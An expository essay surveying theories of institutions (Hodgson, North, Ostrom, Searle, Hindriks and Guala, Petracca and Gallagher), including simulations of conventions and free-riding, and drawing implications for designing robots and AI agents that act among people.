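# Institutions as coordination artefacts, and their use in designing AI and robotic systems

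## Why groups need institutions

An institution is a lasting system of rules, roles and expectations that structures how members of a group act towards one another. *What Are Institutions?* (Hodgson, 2006) gives language, money, law, systems of weights and measures, table manners and firms as examples. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have long studied how institutions arise and what they do for people, and some engineers have since taken an interest. *Institutional Robotics* (Silva and Lima, 2007) proposed controlling teams of robots through a network of institutions. It treated institutions as coordination artefacts, meaning things that agents make or maintain so that their actions fit together. Whether that idea helps anyone build robots or AI agents that act among people depends a good deal on what institutions do for human groups.

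### The vocabulary, at a school crossing

At a crossing outside a school in a British town, cars keep to the left. This is a convention, a regular way of acting that each person follows because others do, even though another would work just as well, as keeping right does in France. Drivers must also stop when the crossing patrol holds up the sign. This is a norm, a standard for what someone in a given position must, may or must not do.

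A school crossing patrol's job is a role. Whoever holds the sign has the power to halt traffic and the duty to look first, and both pass to a substitute when the usual person is ill. A machine, such as a traffic light, can fill part of this role. The council that employs the patrol is an organisation, which is an institution with members, positions and a procedure for making decisions in its own name. Road traffic is also an institution, in the sense of all the rules, roles and expectations that drivers and pedestrians share. Together with the cars, painted lines, sign and people, it forms a socio-technical system, which is a working whole made up of people, technical devices and the rules that connect them.

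The rules at the crossing restrict everybody, but they also let children cross and cars move at a reasonable speed. Hodgson stresses that institutions enable as well as constrain, because definitions that mention only constraint tend to obscure this.

### Three views of what counts

Social scientists disagree about what counts as an institution. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". They are the rules of the game, and organisations such as firms, churches, trade unions and political parties are the players. This distinction suited his aim of explaining why some economies have done so much better than others over centuries. He argued that pirate organisations will appear if the rules reward piracy, and firms will appear if they reward production.

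Hodgson counts organisations as institutions. A firm has rules about who belongs to it, who is in charge and who answers to whom, so even on North's terms it is a system of rules. Hodgson accepts that an economist may model a firm as a single player, just as a mathematician may model a satellite as a particle when plotting its path. But an economist who defines a firm as a player, rather than only modelling it as one, can no longer see the conflicts inside it. Hodgson put this to North by letter in 2002. North agreed that organisations have players and rules of their own, and said he had called them players to simplify the study of whole economies. Their disagreement, the best known in this literature, was therefore mostly a difference in what they wanted to explain.

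North and Hodgson agreed less about unwritten rules. In his letters, North uses "rule" only for what courts and similar bodies enforce, and treats norms, which a person's peers enforce, as separate. Hodgson objects that the important cases do not divide so neatly. Caste in India and class in Britain shape conduct without needing a statute, and a legal contract relies on customs that nobody wrote into it. The wider sense of "rule", which includes norms, seems better for thinking about machines among people, since much of what a robot in a hospital corridor would have to respect (who gives way, how close is too close) is not law.

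Elinor Ostrom, who studied how farmers and fishers manage shared water and fish stocks, counted only "working rules" as institutions. *Institutional Robotics Institutions for Social Robots* (Silva, Pereira and Lima, 2015) quotes her description of these as rules "actually used, monitored, and enforced" when people choose what to do. A speed limit that every driver ignores fails this test. Hodgson similarly holds that an ignored law is a mere proclamation until people acquire the habit of following it. But he warns against equating an institution with the behaviour it produces. The British monarchy still exists while the royal family is asleep, and its unused powers fade only if nobody exercises them for long enough. Ostrom's test therefore needs to allow for periods when a rule is not in use. With that allowance, it is a useful check on designers, because writing a rule into a specification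 does not by itself make it an institution.

These definitions leave open whether people keep to an institution's rules because of a balance of interests, a shared acceptance of status or something else. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, insists that defining a class of things and analysing it are different tasks.

### Coordination without a coordinator

Institutions can ease at least two kinds of problem that groups face. In a coordination problem, people gain by matching their actions and can do so in more than one way. In a cooperation problem, each person gains by not contributing, though everyone would be better off if everyone contributed.

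Choosing a side of the road is a coordination problem. A British driver who prefers the left will still drive on the right in France, and will want everyone else to do the same. Hodgson points out that such rules are largely self-enforcing. Tax rules, however, need someone to enforce them, because a person who evades tax gains at the expense of those who pay.

Caldas and Coelho (1999), in *The Origin of Institutions*, simulated three situations to see how far a group can get when it has no enforcer and its members cannot talk to one another. They modified a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on natural selection, in which strings of 0s and 1s that do well leave more copies. Here each string encoded one player's rule, such as "choose green". In every round, each player scored all the choices just made by the payoff they would bring, then picked one to copy at random, with higher-scoring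 choices more likely to be picked. Occasionally the player combined two copied strings, or a digit flipped at random, which stood in for experimenting. The usual algorithm applies one measure of quality to every string. Here each player judged by its own payoff instead, so nothing in the program aimed at a good result for the group.

In the simplest situation, 100 players each chose one of 16 colours, and each earned more when more of the others chose the same one. Apart from a few random changes, their choices converged on a single colour. In nine of the ten runs, that colour was among the most frequent in the random starting population, and in the remaining run it was the second most frequent. The players had formed a convention without intending to, and because all colours were worth the same, the group lost nothing by leaving the choice to chance.

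Caldas and Coelho then made some colours worth more than others. The players still converged, but on the best colour in only five of ten runs. In the other five, they settled on an inferior colour and stayed there.

As an example of this trap, suppose colour *k* pays each player who chooses it *k* times the number of players who choose it, and ten players have settled on colour 5. Each earns 5 × 10 = 50, but would earn 16 × 10 = 160 if all ten were on colour 16. The table gives the earnings as players move from colour 5 to colour 16.

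| Players on colour 16 | Each of them earns | Each player still on colour 5 earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 |
| 1 | 16 | 45 |
| 2 | 32 | 40 |
| 3 | 48 | 35 |
| 4 | 64 | 30 |
| 10 | 160 | – |

A player who moves alone drops from 50 to 16. Three who move together get 48 each, so at least four must move together to earn more than before. The group could also escape if two players accepted a temporary loss. A third would then earn more by joining them (48) than by staying put (40), and everyone after that would have a stronger reason to follow. But the first two would have to trust the others to respond. Escape gets harder as the group grows. With 100 players on colour 5, each earning 500, 32 must move together to come out ahead.

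These illustrative payoffs are steeper than the simulated ones. They follow Silva and Lima's retelling, in which colour 16 has 16 times the payoff of colour 1. A working-paper version of the study, Caldas and Coelho (1999), in *Agents, Groups and Institutions*, gives the rule used in the simulation. A colour's payoff was the number of players choosing it multiplied by 1 + 0.2*i*, where *i* is the colour's position in the list. Under that rule the best colour was worth at most about four times the worst, but the trap has the same structure.

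Silva and Lima observe that even a player who knew all the payoffs could neither earn more by moving alone nor get the group to follow. The working paper also describes how information is lost as the group converges. Players copy what they see others do, so once nearly everyone has chosen the same colour, the alternatives are almost never seen and only a random change brings one back. Caldas and Coelho compare the result with the QWERTY keyboard, a standard example in economics of an early accident that later users find hard to undo.

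The five-in-ten result comes from a small number of runs of one model, whose players imitate and cannot speak. Silva and Lima write that convergence on the best colour is "unlikely" without a chance to agree on a joint strategy, which is a stronger claim than an even split supports. Caldas and Coelho conjecture that discussion would improve the odds, but they did not simulate it. The result does show that spontaneous order can settle on a poor outcome even when everybody's interests coincide. Deliberate rules could therefore be useful, but the result does not show that they would work well.

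### Contributions that can be misreported

In the third situation, the players' interests conflict. Each player puts money in an envelope and announces how much is inside. The experimenter adds up the real contributions, invests the total and shares out the proceeds in proportion to the *announced* amounts. Each player profits most by putting in nothing and announcing the maximum, but if everyone does this, there is nothing to share.

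Caldas and Coelho gave each simulated player two traits: an announced contribution between 0 and 50, and a "moral disposition" between 0 and 1 that determined how far it followed the unstated rules to contribute and not to lie. Players could copy both traits. At first, real contributions rose along with announced ones. Once announced contributions reached the maximum, they stayed near it while real contributions fell towards zero, and by about generation 120 the collective payoff had disappeared. Large groups of people behave similarly in experiments: they tend to contribute in early rounds and then drift into free-riding. The early generosity is hard to explain if people are purely self-interested, as is the later collapse if they simply absorb norms.

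In another run, an outside monitor opened every envelope and penalised anyone whose announcement did not match the contents. Real and announced contributions both reached the maximum by generation 20 and stayed near it, with some fluctuation. Full monitoring can therefore sustain cooperation in this model, but the programmers supplied the monitor, so nobody in the group had to invent it or do the inspecting.

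Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, calls this kind of solution a sleight of hand at times, because the theorist does not ask what motivates the enforcer. She asked how a group could manage without one. Suppose farmers agree to take turns drawing water from a canal. In a drought, a farmer who draws water out of turn may save a whole crop. Let *C* be a farmer's return from keeping the rule, *B* the return from breaking it and *S* the penalty. When *B* is larger than *C*, the farmer has reason to comply only if someone would detect the breach and the penalty is large enough that *C* > *B* − *S*. Detection takes effort, though, and all the farmers benefit when one of them keeps watch, so watching is itself a contribution that each would rather leave to somebody else. Without monitoring, nobody's promise to comply is credible, and without credible promises there is little point in proposing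 rules.

Agreement can fail even where interests are closer. Ostrom discusses an argument by the political scientist Robert Bates that people in a coordination problem may all want a common rule but still fight over which one, because different rules favour different people. Yet some groups do manage to write rules, commit to them and monitor one another. Ostrom took these successes as evidence against theories that ruled this out, and she based her design principles on the features of the groups that lasted.

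### When the group chooses badly

Caldas and Coelho also let their players choose the rule for sharing the proceeds. Everyone now had to contribute at least 35, and the monitor checked each player with probability 0.9. Each player had a "size", which set the weight of its vote and grew as the player saved part of its earnings. The group used one sharing rule for fifty generations and another for the next fifty. It then voted, and did so again every twenty generations.

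The initial rule did not divide the proceeds in proportion to contributions, and contributions and payoffs declined under it. They recovered under the alternative. When all players started with the same size, they voted unanimously for the alternative and kept it to the end of the run. When sizes varied at random between 0 and 20, the initial rule won a majority of the votes without the support of a majority of the voters. It benefited large players and hurt small ones, and the group's payoffs were low and rather unstable.

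The weighted vote was a modelling choice, so the result doesn't show how often real groups end up this way. It is consistent with North's reading of economic history, in which those with the bargaining power to make formal rules usually make them to serve their own interests rather than society's. Monitoring solved the problem in the envelope game, but Caldas and Coelho suggest that where power is unequal, a high level of monitoring can help a bad rule persist.

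## What keeps an institution in place

The monitor in Caldas and Coelho's envelope game kept every player honest, but the programmers had put it there and it could not stop monitoring. Real monitors are people, who can neglect the job, so something has to keep them doing it. Philosophers and economists disagree about what ultimately does this. They have proposed the rules themselves, a balance of interests, a shared acceptance of status and, more recently, everyday practice.

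### Rules that people follow and rules they ignore

North describes institutions as constraints that people have devised. Writing a constraint down is not enough to make people obey it, so his account also needs to explain why they do. *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2015) illustrates this problem with two laws. In 2010, French politicians proposed repealing a 1799 law that forbade women to wear trousers. Nobody had tried to apply it for a long time, and most people had forgotten it. Speed limits are harder to explain because every driver knows them, yet in many North American states where the limit is 65 miles per hour, many cars travel at between 65 and 75.

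Hindriks and Guala sketch how 75 could become the real speed limit on a road where the official limit is 65. It would be pointless for the police to stop everyone who drives at 67, so they fine all the drivers well above 75, some of those close to it and none of those below 70. Drivers then have a reason to stay under about 75, and the police have a reason not to stop those who do. The drivers and police are in an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. The official limit still matters because it indicates roughly where fines begin. Hindriks and Guala also point out that the codified limit is still 65, which a description of the traffic alone would leave out.

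Ostrom counted only rules that people use, monitor and enforce. The speed-limit example suggests that a rule passes her test only if following it and enforcing it are both worthwhile, given what everybody else is doing.

### Patterns that sustain themselves

If a balance of reasons does the work, perhaps the institution simply is that balance. The philosopher David Lewis gave this idea its classic form in *Convention* (1969). He considered a regularity in how people act in some recurring situation, such as driving on the left. In the strict version of his definition, which Smit quotes, such a regularity is a convention when:

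- everyone conforms to it, and expects everyone else to;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- everyone would have preferred some alternative, incompatible regularity on the same condition.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow for exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some regularities, such as eating and sleeping, are not conventions. People could not have settled on an alternative to them.

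Such a convention sustains itself because drivers see every day that others behave as they expect. In 1981 the economist Andrew Schotter extended the approach to institutions in general, which he defined as "regularities in behaviour which are agreed to by all members of a society".

Lewis concentrated on cases where people don't much mind which solution they reach, but often they do. Suppose two farmers, A and B, both want to use the same field. If both use it, they fight and get nothing. If one uses it and the other waits, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both wait, each gets 1. Hindriks and Guala use this game as a simple model of private property. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

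| | B uses the field | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the field | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

There are two stable outcomes in which each farmer does the same thing every time, and the farmers prefer different ones. Nothing about the farmers determines which of them should give way.

The farmers could each toss a coin in private and use the field on heads. All four outcomes are then equally likely, so each farmer can expect (0 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1. If one farmer tosses a coin, the other averages 1 by using the field, which brings 0 or 2 with equal chances, and always gets 1 by waiting. Neither can therefore gain by changing strategy alone, so private tossing is an equilibrium. It is wasteful, though, because the farmers fight a quarter of the time and leave the field idle another quarter.

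Now suppose they toss one coin where both can see it. On heads A uses the field and B waits, and on tails they swap. Each gets 2 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 1.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because the farmer whose turn it is would get 1 instead of 2 by waiting, and the other would get 0 instead of 1 by using the field. An equilibrium in which players tie their actions to a signal is called a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

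Other signals can replace the coin, such as traffic lights at a junction. Hindriks and Guala's farmers use the order of arrival. Whoever reaches the field first uses it, and the other stays off. If a farmer arrives first with probability *p*, her average is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. At equal odds this is again 1.5. An unfair signal can be as stable as a fair one. If A arrives first nine times in ten, A averages 1.9 and B only 1.1, but B still has no reason to break the rule, since fighting brings nothing, and B does slightly better than by private tossing.

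The calculation assumes that the farmers meet new partners each time. If the same two met indefinitely, they could build reputations, and other equilibria would become possible.

### What butterflies lack

Male speckled wood butterflies play the same game. They patrol patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, where they mate with passing females. When a male enters a patch that another already holds, the two fight briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. The butterflies follow the rule of first occupation and reach the same equilibrium, but few people would say that they have the institution of property.

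Hindriks and Guala argue that human institutions are more flexible than animal conventions. A butterfly responds to a narrow set of signals, such as who was there first, and a group of butterflies could not agree to take turns instead. People can, because they represent what to do in a given situation and can replace that representation with another. Hindriks and Guala therefore define institutions as *rules in equilibrium*. People face a coordination problem with several solutions, tie their actions to a signal, and can represent the resulting pattern in symbols. The economist Masahiko Aoki, on whom Hindriks and Guala draw, similarly defined an institution as a "self-sustaining, salient pattern of social interaction" that is represented by rules every agent knows.

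The butterfly objection has little force against Lewis's own account, because that account requires common knowledge, which butterflies lack. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, stress that convention for Lewis rests on people's knowledge of one another's "self-consciously flexible behavior". The objection counts against accounts that require only a stable pattern of behaviour.

Hindriks and Guala's conditions also rule out some equilibria among people. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, but neither player needs to think about the other to reach it, so it is not an institution.

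These conditions may be too strict. Rabinowicz (2018), in *Are Institutions Rules in Equilibrium?*, objects that some institutions have rules that are not in equilibrium and are not meant to be. He also sees no reason to require a signal in every case. Driving gives this second objection some support, because Hindriks and Guala treat the history of past driving as the signal but concede that following it leads to much the same result as an unconditional rule to keep left. The first objection is harder to assess, because a rule that seems against people's interests to follow may be in equilibrium once penalties and guilt are counted.

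### Status by acceptance

John Searle, a philosopher of language and mind, objects in *Status functions and institutional facts* (2015) that game theorists assume people already know what property or a prison is, and then ask how people behave around it. He wants to know what makes a piece of paper count as money.

A twenty-dollar bill works as money only because people collectively accept it as money, whereas a knife cuts because of its physical structure. Searle calls a function that depends on collective acceptance a *status function*. The rule behind it has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, certain printed notes (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C), and squirrel pelts counted as money in medieval Finland.

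A status carries what Searle calls *deontic powers*, such as rights, duties, permissions and authorisations. These give people reasons for action that do not depend on their desires. A man who has promised an editor an article has a reason to write it even if he does not want to and would gain nothing from it. Searle argues that, as far as anyone knows, no animal other than humans can act on an obligation against its desires, so for him this ability separates property from the butterfly's patch of sunlight.

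Searle also holds that declarations create institutional facts and further declarations maintain them. People renew a status each time they call a field someone's property or address someone as the president.

As Smit and Buekens (2023) explain, Searle originally held that the recognition behind a status is *irreducibly* collective, meaning that the attitude "we recognise this as money" is more than many people each recognising it. *The Normativity of Institutions* (Guala, 2015) tests this doctrine of collective intentionality against apartheid in South Africa. The rules of apartheid determined which buses people could take and where they could live. Nelson Mandela recalled in his memoirs that the black lawyers at his firm were expected not to drink from the same cups as white employees. These rules were institutions, and most people conformed to them. White South Africans may have agreed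 among themselves to enforce the rules, but black South Africans had not, and the purpose of the rules was to deny that the two groups belonged to one community.

By 2010 Searle had weakened his account to require only collective recognition, which people can give to an institution they think is bad. He also granted that some of this recognition reduces to individual attitudes plus mutual belief. That is close to the expectations and common knowledge in Lewis's account, so the two camps disagree about what people need to have in mind less than they appear to in their polemics.

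### Where the right comes from

Hindriks and Guala tried to absorb status into their own account. They began with the farmers' two strategies. A uses the field if A came first and stays off if B did, and B does the reverse. They summed these up in a single *regulative* rule, meaning one that tells people how to act:

- Whoever first occupies a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use.

They then introduced the word "property" and split the rule in two:

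- If a person first occupies a piece of land, it is her property.
- Whoever has land as her property has the right to its exclusive use.

Together, these make a *constitutive* rule of Searle's "X counts as Y" kind, with the consequences of being Y spelled out. Deleting "property" and joining the halves restores the original rule, and the same behaviour complies with both versions. On this view, a constitutive rule is a regulative rule with a name inserted between its conditions and its consequences. The name is still useful because it saves thought when many rules depend on who owns what, and it lets different starting points, such as pelts and banknotes, lead to the same status.

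Searle objects to the step before the split. The strategies cover only using the field and staying off it, but the summary includes a right. "How did that 'right' get in there?" he asks. A farmer who follows the strategies uses the field whenever she arrives first, but a real owner does not have to do anything. Searle concludes that no set of instructions could create a right, because instructions regulate existing behaviour, whereas a constitutive rule creates a new kind of fact.

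He is right about that step. Splitting the rule shows that a rule about rights can be stated without the word "property", but not that a pair of strategies is enough without the notion of a right. Guala partly fills this gap by observing that one person's right is usually another's duty, and the strategies do include an instruction for the latecomer to stay off. But they omit the owner's freedom to leave the field idle, lend it or sell it. A longer list of strategies could cover some of this, but the two sides disagree about whether any list would amount to a right.

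### Whether incentives are enough

In *Developing the incentivized action view of institutional reality* (2014), J. P. Smit, Filip Buekens and Stan du Plessis analyse an institution in terms of the actions that go with it and people's incentives to perform them. On this view, a line on the ground is a border because people have incentives to treat it in certain ways, and no extra level of fact is needed to make it one. Guala lists their account among those similar to his own.

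The nineteenth-century economist Carl Menger explained money as the result of individuals pursuing their own interests, each accepting in trade what others would accept in turn. Tieffenbach (2010), in *Searle and Menger on Money*, counts this as a counterexample to Searle's claim that every institutional fact involves collective intentionality. But she finds that Menger's assumption of self-interest prevents him from explaining the rights and obligations that money involves. For example, self-interest can explain why a shopkeeper accepts a banknote that her supplier will accept from her, but not why the customer then owes her nothing.

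Guala brings duties into the equilibrium account by treating a breach of duty as a loss of payoff. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the player she exploits gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now add a norm that one ought to cooperate with a cooperator, and let *δ* (delta) be the loss from breaking it. A lone defector then gets 3 − *δ*. Once *δ* reaches 1, she no longer gains by exploiting a cooperator, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual defection. Ostrom's condition for the canal has the same structure, with *C* = 2, *B* = 3 and *S* = *δ*. In Guala's version, the loss can be guilt as well as a fine.

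The norm has changed the players' problem into a coordination problem with a good solution and a bad one. They still need some way to settle on the good one.

Guala does not claim to have explained obligation. Someone who says "you ought to slow down" may mean that you will be fined, that she will be angry, that you will lose your reputation, or that you will be a bad person if you hit somebody. He thinks a theory of institutions should allow for all of these meanings. The risk is that *δ* can be set to fit any behaviour. If a man keeps a promise that is against his interests, one can always say that he would have felt too guilty to break it. Guala answers that *δ* can be measured if one knows what the person would have done without the norm, as with a householder who clears snow from the pavement when he would rather watch television. Such evidence is hard to get.

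Searle's strongest counterexample is the practice of making promises. Leaving the law aside, his only reason for driving on the right in the United States is that everyone else does. But he would still be bound to keep a promise even if most people broke most of theirs. This seems true of the obligation, but Searle also accepts Kant's point that promising would cease to exist if everyone broke every promise. The practice survives only if enough people keep their promises, and incentives help explain why they do. Searle himself remarks that equilibrium theorists are answering a different question from his. Their answer is more informative about what keeps an institution in place.

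Searle uses the Homestead Act of 1862 to show that federal law, rather than an equilibrium, distributed the land. The Act gave 160 acres to anyone who lived on the land, built a house and farmed there for five years. He adds that people cheated on a large scale, with members of one family claiming adjacent plots to build one big farm. The law created the right to the land, but anyone predicting how the scheme would work had to look at the incentives.

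### Norms in practice

The accounts so far mostly place rules in people's heads, in their behaviour or in law books. In *Economic cognitive institutions* (2020), Enrico Petracca and Shaun Gallagher apply the idea of the *extended mind* to institutions. On this idea, a person's thinking can include things outside the skull, such as a notebook that someone with a poor memory relies on. They define a cognitive institution as one without which some cognitive processes would not exist or even be possible. For example, nobody could judge a contract void without a legal system. Searle, by contrast, holds that all mental reality is in the minds of individuals.

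*Norms are relational* (Petracca and Gallagher, 2025) argues that norms exist only within practices. Using the example of a traffic warden at a crossroads, it locates the norm in the way wardens, drivers and pedestrians adjust to one another. The economist Daniil Frolov maintains instead that a rule is a piece of mental content. Petracca and Gallagher object that this would require copies of the rule in the heads of the warden, the drivers and the legislators, and in statute books and driving manuals, which they find needlessly elaborate.

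Petracca and Gallagher imagine a crossroads with no warden, where a passer-by sees children in the road and holds up her hand. No rule tells drivers to obey her, but most would stop. Experienced drivers no longer consult a rule when they reach a crossroads, just as cyclists no longer need the training wheels they learned with. Petracca and Gallagher suggest that practice usually comes before rules, and that people sometimes write it down later.

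The example of the passer-by is persuasive about how much people do without consulting a rule, but the broader claim is weaker. It rests largely on parsimony. Petracca and Gallagher say it is plausible that practice came before traffic rules, but they don't document this history. The claim also poorly fits a case Guala mentions, in which the Swedish government moved all traffic to the other side of the road in 1967. On the first morning, Sweden had no practice of driving on the right that could embody the norm, so drivers had to keep the new rule in mind. Petracca and Gallagher do allow that explicit rules can help people learn. With that allowance, their view is compatible with much of the equilibrium account, and they cite a self-enforcing equilibrium as one explanation of why drivers stop for the warden.

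### What a designer has to settle

Some of these disputes make little difference to anyone building a machine that must act among people. Hindriks and Guala's rule requires the same conduct with or without the word "property", so a designer can use whichever version is easier to program. It also doesn't matter to the designer whether driving on the left counts as an institution, which Searle denies and Hindriks and Guala affirm. Whether recognition is irreducibly collective would matter mainly to someone asking if a machine can recognise a status.

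The dispute over whether institutions are rules or equilibria matters for robot design. Suppose a hospital announces that delivery robots have priority in a corridor. If hurried nurses gain by stepping in front of them, and nobody has a reason to object, the effective rule is that robots wait. A robot given only the announced rule will keep predicting that people will move, while one given only the observed pattern can't identify a nurse who gives way as following the announced rule.

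Searle's point about rights matters in practice even if the reduction succeeds. If two robots use the farmers' strategies to share a charging bay, each will occupy the bay whenever it arrives first, even with a full battery. Neither can give up its turn when the other is about to run out of power. To do that, a robot needs to treat priority as something its holder may use, waive or pass on.

If Petracca and Gallagher are right, designers should look for norms in what people do as well as in written rules. A car programmed only from the highway code would have no instruction to stop for the passer-by's raised hand, so its designers would also have to study how people behave at crossroads.

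The question of obligation matters most when a broken promise would go unnoticed. People who rely on a promise expect it to be kept even then, and even if breaking it would benefit whoever made it. A machine that decided whether to keep its promises by weighing the likely penalty would break them in those cases, even if *δ* describes the average person well.

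## Institutions as coordination artefacts

The farmers' coin helps people coordinate by acting as a signal, and the twenty-dollar bill does so through a status that people accept. Tummolini and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The cognitive and behavioral mediation of institutions*, argue that institutions are a specific kind of coordination artefact. If they are right, the office of judge is the same broad kind of thing as a wall or a seat at a table, and a designer can ask how the office works and who has to understand it, as with any other tool.

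### What counts as an artefact

*Institutional approaches to the micro-macro link within human societies* (Silva, 2010) starts from a very broad definition of an artefact as the result of something an agent does, for that agent or another to use. An artefact doesn't have to be an object. For example, footprints that someone leaves across a minefield for others to follow are an artefact. A coordination artefact is one shaped to coordinate what agents do. Coordination here includes a single person's act if it helps keep people out of one another's way.

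Software engineers had already used the term more narrowly. Ricci and colleagues (2005) defined coordination artefacts as components that provide coordination services to software agents while a system is running. A shared list that assigns jobs would be one example. Somebody has to design such a component, but Tummolini and Castelfranchi also include things that nobody designed, such as the path that walkers wear across a park. The walkers who take the short cut do not intend to make a path, but others see the trodden grass and follow it, until most people treat it as the way across.

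Many institutions, like the path, have no designer, so "artefact" seems the wrong word for them. Miller (2005), in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, holds that people have designed the physical properties of a paradigm artefact to achieve certain outcomes. A log that people sit on has a function, but it is not an artefact in this sense because nobody shaped it for sitting.

The path differs from the log, though, because walkers made it and maintain it by walking on it. If they stopped, the grass would grow back. The line between design and growth is also blurred for ordinary tools. *Institutional Environments* (Silva, Ventura and Lima, 2008) recalls Karl Marx's surprise at learning that Birmingham produced five hundred kinds of hammer. Nobody could have predicted that number just from knowing that hammers are for hitting things. Institutions can develop in a similar way. Silva and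 Lima allow an institution to change through small modifications that some agents begin and others do not oppose.

If "artefact" covers whatever people produce and keep in use, as in this reply, the word no longer implies that anybody checked whether the thing works well. Caldas and Coelho's players, for example, produced and kept up a convention on an inferior colour.

### From a wall to a wedding

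Artefacts work partly through their physical features, which make some movements easy and others hard, and partly through what people know about them. Tummolini and Castelfranchi arrange their cases by how much each contributes.

The wall of a house separates the people inside from those outside, whether or not they understand its purpose. Sitting down at a shared table takes some understanding, because a guest must recognise that an occupied chair is taken. The central island of a roundabout forces drivers to slow down and turn, but traffic rules set the direction, so drivers must also recognise an obligation. On an open road, the convention of keeping to one side needs no physical device and works only because drivers recognise it.

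In the last case, a priest called Paul marries John and Mary. Here the participants' recognition makes possible something that several people do together.

| Artefact | Do its physical features matter? | Must people recognise its use? | Must people recognise permissions or obligations? | Whose coordinated action does it enable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a house | Yes | No | No | One agent's |
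| Seat at a shared table | Yes | Yes | No | One agent's |
| Roundabout with traffic rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | One agent's |
| Side of the road | No | – | Yes | One agent's |
| Priest's role | No | Yes | Yes | Several agents' |

The dash marks a case where recognising the convention and recognising how to use it are the same thing.

The steps are less distinct than they appear in the table. A chair with a coat over its back is physically free, yet most guests would feel obliged to leave it alone. A wall only stops people or robots that cannot climb it. Still, the order is useful to a designer because it shows what a machine must be able to recognise before a given artefact will work on it.

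In Tummolini and Castelfranchi's scheme, the priest's role is an institution, but driving on the left is only a coordination artefact. Hodgson's definition does not exclude conventions like driving on the left, and neither does the everyday use of "institution" in economics.

### How one person can marry two others

When Paul says some words and makes some gestures, John and Mary become married. But being married consists largely in how other people, from neighbours to the tax office, treat the couple, and Paul cannot bring that about alone. Tummolini and Castelfranchi therefore regard marrying the couple as a collective action performed through Paul's movements.

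Tummolini and Castelfranchi compare a priest, Paul, marrying John and Mary to someone turning on a light. The person flips a switch, which is the *vehicle action*, and relies on the electrical circuit to do the rest. Paul's words and gestures are the vehicle action for the marriage, and the people who recognise him as a priest take the place of the circuit. They believe that a priest has the power to marry people, so they treat Paul as a priest and, after the ceremony, treat John and Mary as a married couple. Their behaviour gives Paul the power they believe he has, which a passer-by speaking the same words would lack. Tummolini and Castelfranchi call such a power *artificial*.

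This is why they take the role, rather than the rule, as the basic artefact. A rule that certain words make a marriage is incomplete unless it specifies whose words count. The role specifies this, and another priest can take it over without a new agreement. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard's *A dynamic logic of institutional actions* builds the same idea into a formal language that can express that an agent plays a given role. It also separates causing from "counting as", a distinction that limits the comparison with the switch. A switch makes current flow whether or not anyone accepts it, but Paul's words would not make John and Mary married if everybody refused to treat them as married.

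Tummolini and Castelfranchi describe the source of Paul's power as a sort of collective permission. Permission goes further than recognition, because the guests might know that Paul is acting as a priest and still stop the ceremony. His power depends on their letting the act go through and adjusting their own conduct to it. This doesn't require approval, since a guest who dislikes the match still gives permission by treating the couple as married the next day. A power can end when people stop giving permission. Silva and Lima, writing with José Pereira in 2015, suggest that a group of robots could defend itself against an intruder by refusing to accept the intruder's role, which would deprive the intruder of its power.

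*Making out sense of the social world* argues, against North's late work, that people can share an institution without their mental models converging. Castelfranchi (2014), in *Minds as social institutions*, holds that collective action would be impossible without shared or ascribed mental contents, but adds that the mind a person has to "wear" in a role often matters more than the private one. For example, a judge may privately despise a defendant while everyone in court treats the judge as someone who wants to hear the evidence. The participants need compatible expectations about the judge, but their private beliefs can be very different.

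Silva objects to the wedding example for a different reason, finding it misleading to call Paul's act a single-agent action when it depends on rules and practices built up over a long time. Even the light switch works only because people discovered electricity, wired the house and taught others what switches do. Tummolini and Castelfranchi do acknowledge that Paul relies on an institutional context, but their example begins with the priest's role already in place, whereas a designer of robots may have to create the roles.

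### Two definitions for robot builders

To help such designers, Silva and Lima (2007) defined institutions as coordination artefacts that "come in many forms", including organisations, teams, norms, conventions, roles, routines, stereotyped ways of interpreting situations, and material objects. One institution can combine several of these forms.

Silva and Lima quote Tummolini and Castelfranchi's proposition about institutions, but they use the word much more broadly, for nearly the whole family of coordination artefacts. This breadth is useful because a wall, a painted line and a rule can sometimes do the same job, and a designer may want to compare them. But it also hides the difference between stopping a robot and obliging it to stop. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018), a later robotics paper that adopts the phrase "coordination artifacts", restores some of this difference by having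 institutions define roles and attach obligations, prohibitions and permissions to them.

In 2008, Silva and colleagues offered a second definition, in which institutions are "cumulative sets of persistent artificial modifications" made to the surroundings or to the inner workings of some of the agents, and "thought to be functional to the collective order". Such a modification might be a traffic sign in the surroundings, or a habit or program inside an agent.

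*Artificial* rules out natural features. A river may keep two quarrelling villages apart, but nobody put it there.

*Persistent* rules out temporary arrangements, such as a passer-by raising a hand to stop traffic once. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of artefacts that language-model agents made in a simulated world, used a similar test. Its AI analyst classed artefacts as institutional structures when they lasted and shaped the behaviour of many agents. It excluded messages that only passed on information, even when the agents had labelled them "CRITICAL" or "EMERGENCY". An observer can measure persistence and reach, but these do not show that the agents recognised any duty, since a worn path also lasts and steers many people.

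The word *cumulative* excludes schemes with no history. Taken strictly, it would exclude every new institution, but new institutions usually build on old ones. A hospital's priority rule for robots, for example, would build on how people already use its corridors. Silva and colleagues complain that designers of artificial systems behave like gods who begin creation again with every new version. They propose storing an institution's old versions as a list of changes to the oldest known one. They treat the designers as the robots' ancestors, who provide the first layer for the robots to modify.

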